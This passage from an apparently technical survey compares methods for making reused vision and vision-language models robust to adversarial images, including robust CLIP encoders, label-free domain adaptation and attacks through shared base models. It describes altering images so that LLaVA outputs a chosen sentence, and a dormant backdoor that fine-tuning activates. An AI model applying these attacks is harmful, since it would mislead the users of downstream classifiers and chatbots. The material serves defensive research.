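where $g_0$ is the original image encoder. The attack pushes the representation as far as it can from where ordinary CLIP put the clean image, and training pulls it back. This needs no labels. The drift penalty of Shafahi and colleagues compared the two models only on clean images, whereas this loss covers the attacked ones as well.

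They prove that if the new vector is within a distance $D$ of the original, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most $2D/\|g_0(x)\|$. For an original vector of length 10 and a shift of 0.5, the maximum change is 0.1. The bound covers class names not considered during training, but only if the shift is also small on the new images. Training on ImageNet doesn't ensure that for X-rays.

Training with FARE for two passes through ImageNet, with ten attack steps, took only about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training. The table gives results for the large model, with averages over the 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

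| Model and training radius | ImageNet, clean | New datasets, clean | New datasets, 2/255 | New datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE has a clear advantage over TeCoA in clean accuracy, about 7 points on new datasets. Its half-point lead under attack at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, where it got 50% right with or without an attack, presumably by giving nearly every image the same answer. Without PCAM, the two methods tie at about 31%. Neither preserves accuracy on images very unlike those in ImageNet. On satellite pictures of land use, FARE at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%.

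### Attacked web images with their captions

Xing and colleagues argue that both the data and the loss should resemble CLIP's own pretraining. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses one million captioned images from the web. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

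The first term rewards matching each image to the right caption, and the second rewards matching each caption to the right image. The developer trains only the image encoder. Two steps of PGD at 1/255 alter all 256 images in a batch together.

A regularised version adds two penalties, one computed on representations and the other on the probabilities assigned to the captions. Each compares the new model's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean image and with the original CLIP's output on the same attacked image.

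The baselines include PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced PMG-AFT, which adds the penalty on probabilities to TeCoA. TGA-ZSR trains the model to attend to the same parts of an image as ordinary CLIP does. All the models are ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, trained at 1/255. The figures are averages over 14 datasets, and those headed "mean" also average over PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack.

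| Method | Clean | 1/255, mean | 1/255, AutoAttack | 2/255, mean | 4/255, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 62.0% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 22.1% | 21.0% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 18.3% | 4.0% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 25.4% | 0.1% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 35.61% | 34.9% | 20.1% | 5.9% |
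| AdvFLYP, regularised | 55.8% | 38.39% | 37.7% | 21.7% | 5.9% |

The AutoAttack column is more reliable than the average over attacks, because a model can raise its average by withstanding only the weak attacks. TGA-ZSR, for example, scores 38% under PGD but close to 0% under AutoAttack. AdvFLYP leads in both columns, but its regularised version beats PMG-AFT by only 3.8 points under AutoAttack.

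The FARE results in the table look too low. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained the same small CLIP model at 1/255, FARE reached 38.0% and TeCoA 38.2% on their datasets. They used ten attack steps in training, while Xing and colleagues describe two. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) also found TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE within a point of one another under AutoAttack. The table's 11-point gap between FARE and TeCoA probably comes from how Xing and colleagues trained FARE.

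### Does matching the pretraining help?

TeCoA's loss pulls every picture of a class towards the same text vector, so it does nothing to preserve differences within the class, such as a car's make and year. Training on captions might preserve more of these differences, because captions vary from picture to picture and mention things that no list of 1,000 classes includes. The results on car models fit this explanation, with clean accuracy of 34.1% for TeCoA, 48.1% for regularised AdvFLYP and 52.1% for ordinary CLIP.

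The ablations by Xing and colleagues support part of it. The contrastive loss alone doesn't help. When they applied it to ImageNet with class names as captions, accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.2%, a point below TeCoA. (The test is a little unfair to the loss. A batch of 256 pictures from 1,000 classes contains about 33 pairs from the same class, and the loss treats each as a mismatch.)

Training on descriptive captions of ImageNet pictures achieved about four-fifths of regularised AdvFLYP's lead over PMG-AFT, without any web images. Xing and colleagues had another model describe every picture in up to 50 words, then trained on these captions with the contrastive loss and both penalties. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 36.9%, compared with 33.9% for PMG-AFT and 37.7% for regularised AdvFLYP.

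Web images may still help preserve clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on 100,000 unattacked web pairs left average clean accuracy at 62.1%, while using the same number of labelled ImageNet pictures lowered it to 60.5%. But following the pretraining more closely can reduce robustness. Training the text encoder too, as OpenAI did, cut accuracy under AutoAttack by about 4 points. Batches larger than 256 also reduced robustness, although OpenAI used batches of about 32,000 pairs.

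A later comparison goes against the idea. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) trained eight methods on the same captioned images, CC3M. At 2/255, AdvFLYP averaged 29.0% over 16 datasets, below PMG-AFT at 32.5% and FARE at 30.1%. Of the seven methods they also trained on ImageNet, six were more robust than when trained on CC3M. Three of the 16 test sets are ImageNet or variants of it, which favours ImageNet training, but the results still show that captioned web data doesn't guarantee better transfer.

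Their own method, TRAG, refines FARE. FARE penalises shifts of the representation equally in every direction, although only shifts along differences between text vectors can change an answer. TRAG estimates which directions matter by making small changes to the class names' input vectors and measuring how the text encoder's output changes, then penalises shifts in those directions more. The representation moved further under TRAG than under FARE, but the model kept more of ordinary CLIP's correct answers under attack, 46.3% against 39.7%. The refinement itself adds little, since in the same training setup TRAG gave 59.6% clean and 35.1% robust accuracy, against 58.7% and 34.4% with equal penalties.

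### Adversarial pretraining from scratch

All these methods repair a finished model. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a CLIP-style model adversarially from the start, which is much closer to the original proposal. They first trained the text encoder on clean data and froze it. They then trained the image encoder on 5.12 billion attacked samples at low resolution, 512 million at medium resolution and 128 million at high resolution. The attack radius was 4/255 for the first two stages and 8/255 for the last. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs.

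The resulting model, ΔCLIP, was far more robust than the repaired ones. The averages below cover nine datasets, none of them a version of ImageNet.

| Model | Clean average | Average at 4/255 | Car models at 4/255 | Satellite images at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 72.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 47.8% | 23.3% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 56.6% | 23.8% | 12.7% | 11.1% |
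| ΔCLIP | 73.0% | 56.3% | 88.0% | 5.0% |

ΔCLIP matched ordinary CLIP on clean images and more than doubled FARE's accuracy under attack. Some of the gain must come from other differences, because ΔCLIP is a larger network, takes larger images, and trained on over a billion web images with extra machine-written captions. No ordinary model with the same design and data is available to separate these effects. Robustness can also be missing on particular tasks, since accuracy under attack on the satellite images was 5.0%, worse than guessing among the ten classes. Even so, these results are the best evidence so far that a developer can do adversarial training once and get robust classifiers for many tasks without further training.

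Other systems can reuse these encoders too. LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about pictures, passes CLIP's representation of the picture to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues altered pictures so that LLaVA would output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. At a radius of 4/255, the attack succeeded on all 150 attempts with ordinary CLIP and on none after they swapped in a TeCoA or FARE encoder trained at that radius. They didn't retrain the language model. They ran the attack for 10,000 steps, because stopping at 500 would have made even ordinary CLIP look safer than it is.

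These encoders protect only against attacks on the image. That is enough when the developer writes the class names, but not when users supply the text, as in a search engine. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) adapts FARE's loss to the text encoder for such cases.

### How small the attacks are

AdvFLYP's main results use a radius of 1/255, a quarter or an eighth of the 4/255 or 8/255 used in most single-task experiments. At this radius, each pixel value can change by at most one brightness level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

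On CIFAR-10, regularised AdvFLYP got 50.2% under AutoAttack at 1/255, 23.0% at 2/255 and 0.7% at 4/255. The vision transformer that Wang, Ding and Wang adversarially fine-tuned for CIFAR-10 alone got 41.6% even at 8/255.

Training at a larger radius recovers part of this. When Cui and colleagues trained and tested the small CLIP model at matching radii, TRAG's average robust accuracy was 44.4% at 1/255, 35.1% at 2/255 and 22.2% at 4/255. Clean accuracy fell from 63.7% to 54.6% over the same range. Larger models do better, and TRAG reached 49.5% at 2/255 with the large CLIP model. These tests used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, with 20 steps each, so running all four might lower the figures somewhat.

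ΔCLIP's classification tests stop at 4/255, which is standard for ImageNet but half the usual radius for CIFAR-10. The only results at 8/255 are for LLaVA. With ΔCLIP, LLaVA's score for captioning photographs was 120.1 on clean images, and attacks lowered it to 100.1 at 4/255 and 76.4 at 8/255. With FARE, the score fell from 106.8 to 52.8 and then to 30.4.

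## Adapting to a new domain without labels

Suppose a second hospital wants to use the fracture classifier, but its scanner produces darker images. The hospital has thousands of X-rays and nobody to label them. In this problem, called unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has labels for a source domain (the first scanner) but none for the target domain (the second). Researchers often use computer-generated pictures as the source and photographs as the target, because a rendering program can label its pictures automatically.

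Adversarial training needs those missing labels because its attack increases the loss for the correct class. The developer could use the classifier's own predictions as labels, but some will be wrong, especially on an unfamiliar scanner. Most methods therefore train the new classifier (the student) to imitate the predictions or features of a second model (the teacher). FARE similarly used ordinary CLIP as a fixed reference for attacked images.

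### What limits the error on the target domain

A theorem that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 bounds the error on the target domain. Let $e_S(h)$ and $e_T(h)$ be a classifier's error rates on the source and target. Then

$$e_T(h)\;\le\;e_S(h)+\tfrac12 d+\gamma .$$

The divergence $d$ measures how much the two domains differ, based on how often the available classifiers disagree with each other. For each pair of classifiers, we compare how often they disagree on source images with how often they disagree on target images, and $d$ is twice the largest gap over all pairs. The joint error $\gamma$ is the lowest value of $e_S+e_T$ that any single classifier can reach.

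To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target image, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $e_T(h)$ is at most $e_T(h^*)$ plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. That rate is at most $d/2$ higher than on the source. On the source, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $e_S(h)+e_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 4%, $d/2$ is 10 percentage points and the joint error is 6%, the target error is at most 20%.

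*DART* (Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2024) extends this to an attacker who alters the target images. The altered images form a new target domain, so the same argument applies to them. The source error stays the same, because the developer measures it on clean images, but the attacker can increase the other two terms. Attacked X-rays may look less like the source images, which raises $d$, and may be harder for any single classifier to get right, which raises $\gamma$. The theorem takes the worst case over all permitted changes, doubles these two terms and adds a term for the limited number of samples.

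The developer can estimate the divergence without labels, but not the joint error. Ordinary adaptation methods assume that the joint error is small and reduce the divergence, often by training features until a second network can't predict an image's domain from them. If no classifier does well on both scanners, matching their features won't help. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) points out that a small source error doesn't always guarantee a small target error when the domains are far apart. An attacker makes it riskier to assume a small joint error, particularly with a fixed base model whose representation shifts a lot under attack (a high sensitivity score). Wang and colleagues therefore try to reduce all three terms in training, and report that this typically works better than reducing only the source error and the divergence.

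### Copying features from robust models

The simplest way to use a robust base model is to start from it and run an ordinary adaptation method. Awais, Zhou and colleagues tried this in *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) and found that much of the robustness survived. They had expected the approach to fail because adaptation updates the whole network on clean images. They then developed Robust Feature Adaptation (RFA), which also uses robust ImageNet models as teachers.

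A teacher trained on ImageNet doesn't know the new task's classes, so the student copies its features instead of its answers. Copying them one by one would be awkward, since the two networks may have learned similar features in a different order. RFA compares images instead. For a batch of $b$ images, let $Q$ be the matrix whose rows are their features at one layer, and let $G$ be $QQ^\top$ with each row scaled to length 1. Each entry of $G$ then measures how similar two images look to the network. The loss at that layer is

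$$L_{\text{RFA}}=\frac{1}{b^2}\,\|G_{\text{teacher}}-G_{\text{student}}\|_F^2 ,$$

the average squared difference between the two tables of similarities. If the teacher's features for two X-rays are alike, the student learns to make its own features for them alike. The full loss adds this term, summed over several layers, to the classification loss on source images and the ordinary adaptation loss. It needs no target labels and no attacks during adaptation.

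The student starts from a base model adversarially trained at a very small radius, which lowers clean accuracy only slightly. It learns from four teachers that are more robust than the base model, one chosen at random at each step. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD with perturbations limited to about three brightness levels. Office-31 has pictures of office objects from an online shop, a webcam and a digital camera, and Office-Home has household objects in four visual styles. VisDA-2017 tests adaptation from synthetic images to real ones. The ordinary adaptation method is MDD, which trains the features to reduce a measure of divergence.

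| Benchmark | Ordinary start | Robust start | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 88.3% / 1.7% | 80.7% / 67.5% | 84.2% / 74.3% |
| Office-Home | 67.9% / 5.8% | 63.3% / 43.4% | 65.4% / 51.1% |
| VisDA-2017 | 72.2% / 4.0% | 67.7% / 39.5% | 72.9% / 47.7% |

Comparing similarities worked much better than copying features directly. On VisDA, the similarity loss gave a robust accuracy of 47.7%, while two losses that copied features directly gave 18.9% and 8.3%.

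However, the trusted model still seems to contribute mainly as a starting point, even though RFA is built around teachers. When the student started from an ordinary base model, the teachers raised its robust accuracy on VisDA only from 4.0% to 7.6%, while a slightly robust start gave 40.6%. When combined with other adaptation methods on VisDA, RFA sometimes did worse than a robust start alone. With DANN, for example, RFA reached 34.1%, compared with 38.2% for the robust start alone.

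### Transferring robustness between architectures

A teacher can be more useful when it was trained on the same task as the student. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, use such a teacher to train a new architecture without repeating adversarial training. This matters for anyone who maintains a shared base model, because new architectures appear every year or so and each would normally need its own adversarial training. The method isn't domain adaptation, since the images and labels stay the same.

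Their method trains the student on clean images with the loss

$$\lambda\,L(f(x),y)+D\big(g_{\text{student}}(x),\,g_{\text{teacher}}(x)\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance between the two representations just before the final layer. If the representations have different sizes, the developer adds a layer to one of the networks. The method only needs one extra forward pass per batch, through the teacher.

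On CIFAR-10, the student was a ResNet-50 and the teacher a smaller ResNet-18. Robust accuracy was measured against a strong form of PGD at 8/255, with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training | Time | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1,808 minutes | 85.5% | 48.4% |
| Faster adversarial training | 193 minutes | 83.7% | 50.5% |
| Representation matching | 32 minutes | 80.3% | 48.7% |

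With this teacher and another small one, representation matching was on average about 58 times faster than standard adversarial training, or 17.5 times faster including the teacher's training. But much of this speedup comes from training for fewer epochs with faster arithmetic, which also speeds up adversarial training. Compared with adversarial training sped up in this way, representation matching was 6 times faster, or 2.7 times faster including the teacher's training.

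Accuracy dropped more on larger images. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, representation matching trained a ResNet-50 in 13.7 hours instead of 254. Counting the time to train the teacher, it was 5.4 times faster. Robust accuracy fell from 84.4% to 67.9% and clean accuracy from 95.5% to 88.2%.

The method also works poorly when the student is simpler than the teacher. With a ResNet-50 teacher, a small VGG-11 network reached 23.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about half the accuracy it reached when adversarially trained directly. A developer could therefore use an old base model to train a larger successor, but not to make a small, robust version for cheap devices.

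Vaishnavi and colleagues also show that copying a robust teacher's answers can give a false impression of robustness. Ordinary distillation divides both models' scores by a temperature, here 30, and trains the student to match the teacher's resulting class probabilities. If the tester then omits this division, the student's scores are 30 times larger, which causes gradient masking. The student looked fairly robust when tested this way, but with the division restored, students of two different teachers kept only 2.8% and 20.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 46% to 47% for representation matching.

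### Why adversarial training fails without labels

Neither of these methods attacks the target images in training. A more direct approach generates attacked target images and trains the network to give the same answer for each clean image and its attacked copy. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, found that this works surprisingly badly. On Office-31, adding a loss of this kind to CDAN, an ordinary adaptation method, lowered clean accuracy from 88.2% to 78.8%. Another form of adversarial training, which aligns the attacked images of both domains, lowered it to 69.9%.

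They blame what they call entanglement. Let $D(a,b)$ be the rate at which two sets of answers disagree. The student's errors on clean and attacked target images satisfy

$$e_{\text{clean}}(h)+e_{\text{adv}}(h)\;\le\;D\big(h(x+\delta),\,h(x)\big)+2\,e_{\text{clean}}(h).$$

The clean answer $h(x)$ affects both terms on the right. Training can reduce the disagreement either by correcting the attacked answer or by changing the clean answer to match a wrong attacked one. The second change would raise the training loss if there were labels, but without them nothing reliably opposes it, and the errors can reinforce each other.

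Their remedy is to compare both answers with those of a fixed teacher $t$, which gives

$$e_{\text{clean}}(h)+e_{\text{adv}}(h)\;\le\;D\big(h(x+\delta),\,t(x)\big)+D\big(h(x),\,t(x)\big)+2\,e_{\text{clean}}(t).$$

This follows from applying the same argument to each error. If the student is wrong, either the teacher is wrong too or they disagree. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 12% of clean images, and the student's answers on attacked copies differ from the teacher's answers on the clean originals 5% of the time. Then the student's error under attack is at most 17%.

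The inequality holds for any teacher and any student, so it doesn't show that training will make the disagreement small. It also covers only the attack used to measure the disagreement, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a known attack.

The resulting method, Disentangled Adversarial Robustness Training, is also abbreviated to DART but is unrelated to the method of Wang and colleagues. It has two steps:

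1. Adapt a classifier to the target domain with any ordinary method, then freeze it as the teacher.
2. Train a student of the same architecture on clean and attacked target images. It learns to match the teacher's probabilities on both and the teacher's features on the clean ones.

The attack in the second step uses the teacher's predictions as labels. On Office-Home, replacing them with the true labels changed robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. The loss gives less weight to images on which the teacher is unsure. If the teacher assigns 50% to each class in a two-class X-ray task, the terms that copy its probabilities get no weight.

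### A teacher that is not robust

DART's teacher has no resistance to attack, but it doesn't need any because it only sees clean images. It gives the student the right answers, and the student becomes robust by being attacked during training.

Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo, in *Robust Domain Adaptation through Teacher-Guided Adversarial Training*, a work-in-progress paper from a February 2026 workshop, use the same idea without any source data. Their method, TgRA, starts with two copies of an ordinary pretrained classifier, freezes one as the teacher $t$, and trains the other, $f$, with the loss

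$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(t(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D_{\text{KL}}\big(t(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities. The alternative they test against, TRADES-U, has $f(x)$ instead of $t(x)$ in the second term. A student can make that version of the term zero by giving the same probabilities for every image, which is perfectly stable and useless. With the teacher in both terms, this no longer works, because the teacher's answers differ from image to image.

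The simulated new domains are CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and colour changes added at two levels of severity. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Corruption | β | TgRA | TRADES-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 88.2% / 46.4% | 79.1% / 45.5% |
| None | 12 | 87.9% / 47.5% | 66.7% / 39.3% |
| Stronger level | 6 | 64.2% / 33.2% | 56.6% / 26.7% |
| Stronger level | 12 | 63.2% / 34.2% | 46.7% / 23.3% |

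Raising $\beta$ hardly affected TgRA but made TRADES-U perform much worse. TgRA's low sensitivity to $\beta$ is useful when there are no target labels, because the developer then has no good way to tune $\beta$.

The teacher's mistakes limit the student, as the inequality above suggests. In another test, the teacher saw the clean original of each corrupted picture. At the stronger level with $\beta=6$, clean accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 64.2% to 72.7%, but robust accuracy rose only from 33.2% to 34.8%. The second hospital couldn't do this, since it doesn't have a version of each X-ray taken on the first scanner. The corruptions are also milder than many real changes of domain, and the teacher had already trained on CIFAR-10 with labels.

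### An accurate teacher and a robust start

The teacher and the student's starting point can be different models. *TAROT* (Yang, Lee and Kim, 2025) uses an ordinary classifier, already adapted to the target domain, to label the target images. It then adversarially trains a student that starts from a robust ImageNet model.

Their bound on robust target error helps explain the choice. Like the bound of Wang and colleagues, it contains the clean source error, a divergence that accounts for the attack, and the joint error. It also has a term that grows with the attack radius and with how quickly the student's scores can change near a target image. Adversarial training tends to reduce that rate of change, so this term is probably smaller at the start of adaptation if the base model is robust.

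In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the robust start mattered more as the radius grew. Without it, accuracy dropped sharply at larger radii, and at 16/255 the training loss sometimes did not fall. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* reports similar failures at a fixed radius, and gradually increasing the radius helped. Yang and colleagues didn't report testing a gradual increase, which might provide part of the robust start's benefit.

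Combining an accurate teacher with a robust starting model works well on its own, reaching 44.4% accuracy on Office-Home under AutoAttack at 16/255. The full method, TAROT, also aligns the two domains and reaches 46.8%. On VisDA, alignment left robust accuracy on the real images at 37.8% but raised it on the synthetic source images from 24.1% to 51.2%. A hospital group that wants one classifier for both scanners would benefit from alignment.

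These methods need different things from a trusted model:

| Method | What the pretrained models must provide | Labelled source images | Attacks during adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFA | Robust features from teachers and from the start | Yes | No |
| Representation matching | A robust teacher for the same task, no more complex than the student | Yes, for the same task | No |
| DART | Accurate answers on the target | Only to make the teacher | Yes |
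| TgRA | Accurate answers on the target | No | Yes |
| TAROT | Accurate answers from one model and a robust start from another | Yes | Yes |

Only RFA and representation matching let the user avoid adversarial training, and both need robust models that someone has already trained. DART and TgRA need no robust model, but the user must again attack every batch during training. They also require a different kind of trust in the teacher. It must be right about clean target images, and the developer must believe that nobody has tampered with it.

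### Results under stronger attacks

The reported accuracies vary widely, partly because the tests differ. The next table lists results on the target domain. The DomainNet rows cover 345 classes and are averages over 20 pairs drawn from five visual styles, such as sketches and photographs.

| Benchmark | Method | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | RFA, original test | 84.2% | 74.3% | PGD, about 3/255 (weak) |
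| Office-31 | RFA, retested | 77.0% | 9.3% | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
| Office-31 | DART | 88.0% | 84.9% | AutoAttack, settings doubtful |
| Office-31 | TAROT | 89.3% | 83.3% | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
| Office-Home | RFA, original test | 65.4% | 51.1% | PGD, about 3/255 (weak) |
| Office-Home | RFA, retested | 55.0% | 8.5% | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
| Office-Home | DART | 66.6% | 63.4% | AutoAttack, settings doubtful |
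| Office-Home | TAROT | 68.3% | 46.8% | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
| VisDA-2017 | RFA, original test | 72.9% | 47.7% | PGD, about 3/255 (weak) |
| VisDA-2017 | RFA, retested | 64.9% | 8.7% | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| VisDA-2017 | DART | 77.0% | 76.9% | Iterated FGSM only (weak) |
| VisDA-2017 | TAROT | 67.1% | 37.8% | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| DomainNet | RFA, retested | 22.8% | 9.8% | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
| DomainNet | DART | 38.1% | 18.0% | AutoAttack, apparently 4/255 |
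| DomainNet | TAROT | 35.7% | 22.2% | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
| CIFAR-10, stronger corruption | TgRA | 64.2% | 33.2% | PGD, 8/255 (no AutoAttack) |

RFA's accuracy collapsed in retests by Yang and colleagues, which used a much larger radius and a stronger attack. The larger radius probably explains much of the drop, because in the original work, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered one RFA classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. RFA may still be adequate against an attacker limited to changes of three brightness levels.

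DART's results are harder to believe. On VisDA, the attack apparently lowered the student's accuracy by only 0.1 points. The stated limit is 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which should make the attack very strong. Yet an undefended MDD classifier still had 36.0% accuracy on Office-31 under iterated FGSM, while a comparable classifier had 1.7% under the apparently weaker limit used by Awais and colleagues. Even under AutoAttack, an undefended CDAN classifier had 12.5% accuracy, whereas Yang and colleagues measured exactly 0% for MDD at 16/255. One problem is that the step size of 0.05 is half the permitted change, which leaves the attack little room for fine adjustments.

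DomainNet offers a better comparison, because most of Huang and colleagues' figures for earlier methods on it match those of Yang and colleagues, though a few differ by up to six points. DART's robust accuracy is lower than TAROT's, and slightly lower than the 19.6% from simply combining an accurate teacher with a robust start. Going from sketches to photographs, DART had 52.0% clean accuracy and 48.7% under iterated FGSM, but only 14.6% under AutoAttack. The near-perfect robustness on the other benchmarks would probably not hold up under a properly configured attack.

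Huang and colleagues also tested the student on the target images it had trained on, though the training didn't use their labels. A student can learn to withstand attacks on those images and still be vulnerable on new ones. The second hospital would need to set aside some X-rays for testing and have a radiologist label them, because measuring robust accuracy requires labels. A few hundred labels would be enough for a rough estimate, which is far fewer than the hospital would need to train a classifier.

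## Attacks through a shared or compromised base model

Nearly every method so far starts from a model that someone else trained and an attacker can download. Even if the hospital keeps its fracture classifier private, so that outsiders can't compute gradients through it, an attacker who guesses the base model can search for a small change to an X-ray that greatly changes that model's representation of it. With linear probing, the fracture classifier uses that same representation, so its answer will often change too. The same altered X-ray could also fool any other classifier built on that base model.

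This doesn't worsen the hospital's worst case, because a white-box attacker with the whole classifier can do at least as much damage within the same radius. Reuse matters because it lets outsiders do some of that damage without querying the classifier, and use one attack against many victims.

### How much retraining helps

Rezaei and Liu designed an attack for linear probing that alters an image until one feature of the base model's representation is very large and the others are close to zero. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, tested whether it also fools fully fine-tuned networks. They computed the altered images on a small public ImageNet model, ResNet-18, and tried them on classifiers for five other tasks. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that the classifiers got wrong after the attack.

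| Training on the new task | Dogs | Birds | Human actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New linear head | 96% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning | 89% | 50% | 74% | 55% | 14% |
| Full fine-tuning, penalty on feature drift | 96% | 59% | 94% | 80% | 44% |
| From scratch | 6% | 6% | 6% | 7% | 3% |

Full fine-tuning gave substantial protection on flowers but very little on dogs. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so the features needed little change. Across methods and datasets, the attack succeeded less often the further the adapted network had moved from the base model, in parameters or in features. A penalty on drift therefore made the attack more successful. A similar penalty helped Shafahi and colleagues preserve robustness because their base model was already robust, whereas the base model here was an ordinary one.

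These success rates may not apply to small perturbations. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 102 brightness levels. It took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could reach that limit only by changing a pixel in the same direction at every step. Most changes were probably well below the limit, since networks trained from scratch withstood at least 93% of them. But the experiment doesn't show how often the attack would succeed with a limit of 8/255.

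Training from scratch is much less accurate than full fine-tuning (51.9% against 77.2% on human actions), so Chin and colleagues looked for a compromise. Their method, Renofeation, starts from random parameters and trains the network to copy the base model's features on the new images. To keep the copy from being too exact, it randomly drops a tenth of the features and averages the parameters from many points in training. The attack succeeded 6.9% of the time on average, compared with 74.3% with the drift penalty. Clean accuracy was within two points of the drift penalty's except on dogs, where it was six points lower. Without the dropout and averaging, the attack succeeded 31.8% of the time, so a network can inherit the weakness just by copying the base model's features.

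The attacker in these tests had access only to the base model. Renofeation uses ordinary training on clean images, so a white-box attacker would almost certainly defeat it.

An attacker can also build a model more like the victim's by fine-tuning a copy of the base model on a similar task. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) found that FGSM examples made from digits and small photographs transferred better between networks related by fine-tuning, including two with a common ancestor, than between independently trained ones. Someone who wants to tamper with the hospital's X-rays could therefore fine-tune the same base model on a public set of fracture images and use that copy to design the changes.

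### One pattern for many unseen classifiers

The attack in *Renofeation* needs a separate calculation for every image. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Ban and Dong found patterns that an attacker can compute once and add to any image, without knowing the victim's task, data or parameters. Such a pattern raises the activations in the base model's first layers as far as possible. These layers detect edges and simple textures, which are useful in almost any task, so fine-tuning changes them less than the later layers. The high activations prevent the later layers from picking out the useful features.

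Ban and Dong tested three ordinary base models after fine-tuning on ten tasks, letting the attack change each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. The average error rate under attack was 72.2% for a ResNet-101, 77.8% for a ResNet-50 and 95.3% for a vision transformer. Ban and Dong call these figures success rates, but the figures include images that the classifier gets wrong even without the attack. They also saved each pattern at four points in its calculation and reported the most damaging one, which an attacker with no access to the victim classifier could not have picked. Error rates for the ResNet-101 classifiers ranged from 11% to 95%, so the attack had little effect on some of them.

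The attack would look weak in a test on the base model's own classes. On ImageNet, its basic version fooled the ResNet-101 on 37% of images, compared with 88% for a standard universal perturbation. On the ten new tasks, the attack's rate was 67% and the standard method's was 44%. The standard method pushes images across the nearest boundary between ImageNet classes, and those boundaries disappear when the victim replaces the head. The attack instead raises the early activations, which takes much the same change for any image. Successive steps in computing its perturbation had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.002 for the standard method.

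Longer fine-tuning doesn't necessarily help either. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, one classifier had 95.4% clean accuracy and 55.0% accuracy under attack after five epochs. By epoch 19, clean accuracy had risen to 97.0%, but accuracy under attack had fallen to 29.0%.

Neither *Renofeation* nor *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* tests an adversarially trained base model. Such a model should resist these attacks much better, although a perturbation of 13 brightness levels is larger than the eight that developers usually train against.

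### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

The weaknesses above arise by accident in ordinary training. A malicious supplier can also plant a backdoor, for example by adding training images that contain a trigger and carry the attacker's chosen label.

Full fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor in the base model, but it is not a reliable defense. The success rate of one early attack fell from 99% to 0% when the victim trained every layer. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) introduced a backdoor that is dormant in the released model and is activated by the victim's own training on clean images. After full fine-tuning, its success rate reached 97% in the attacker's best case.

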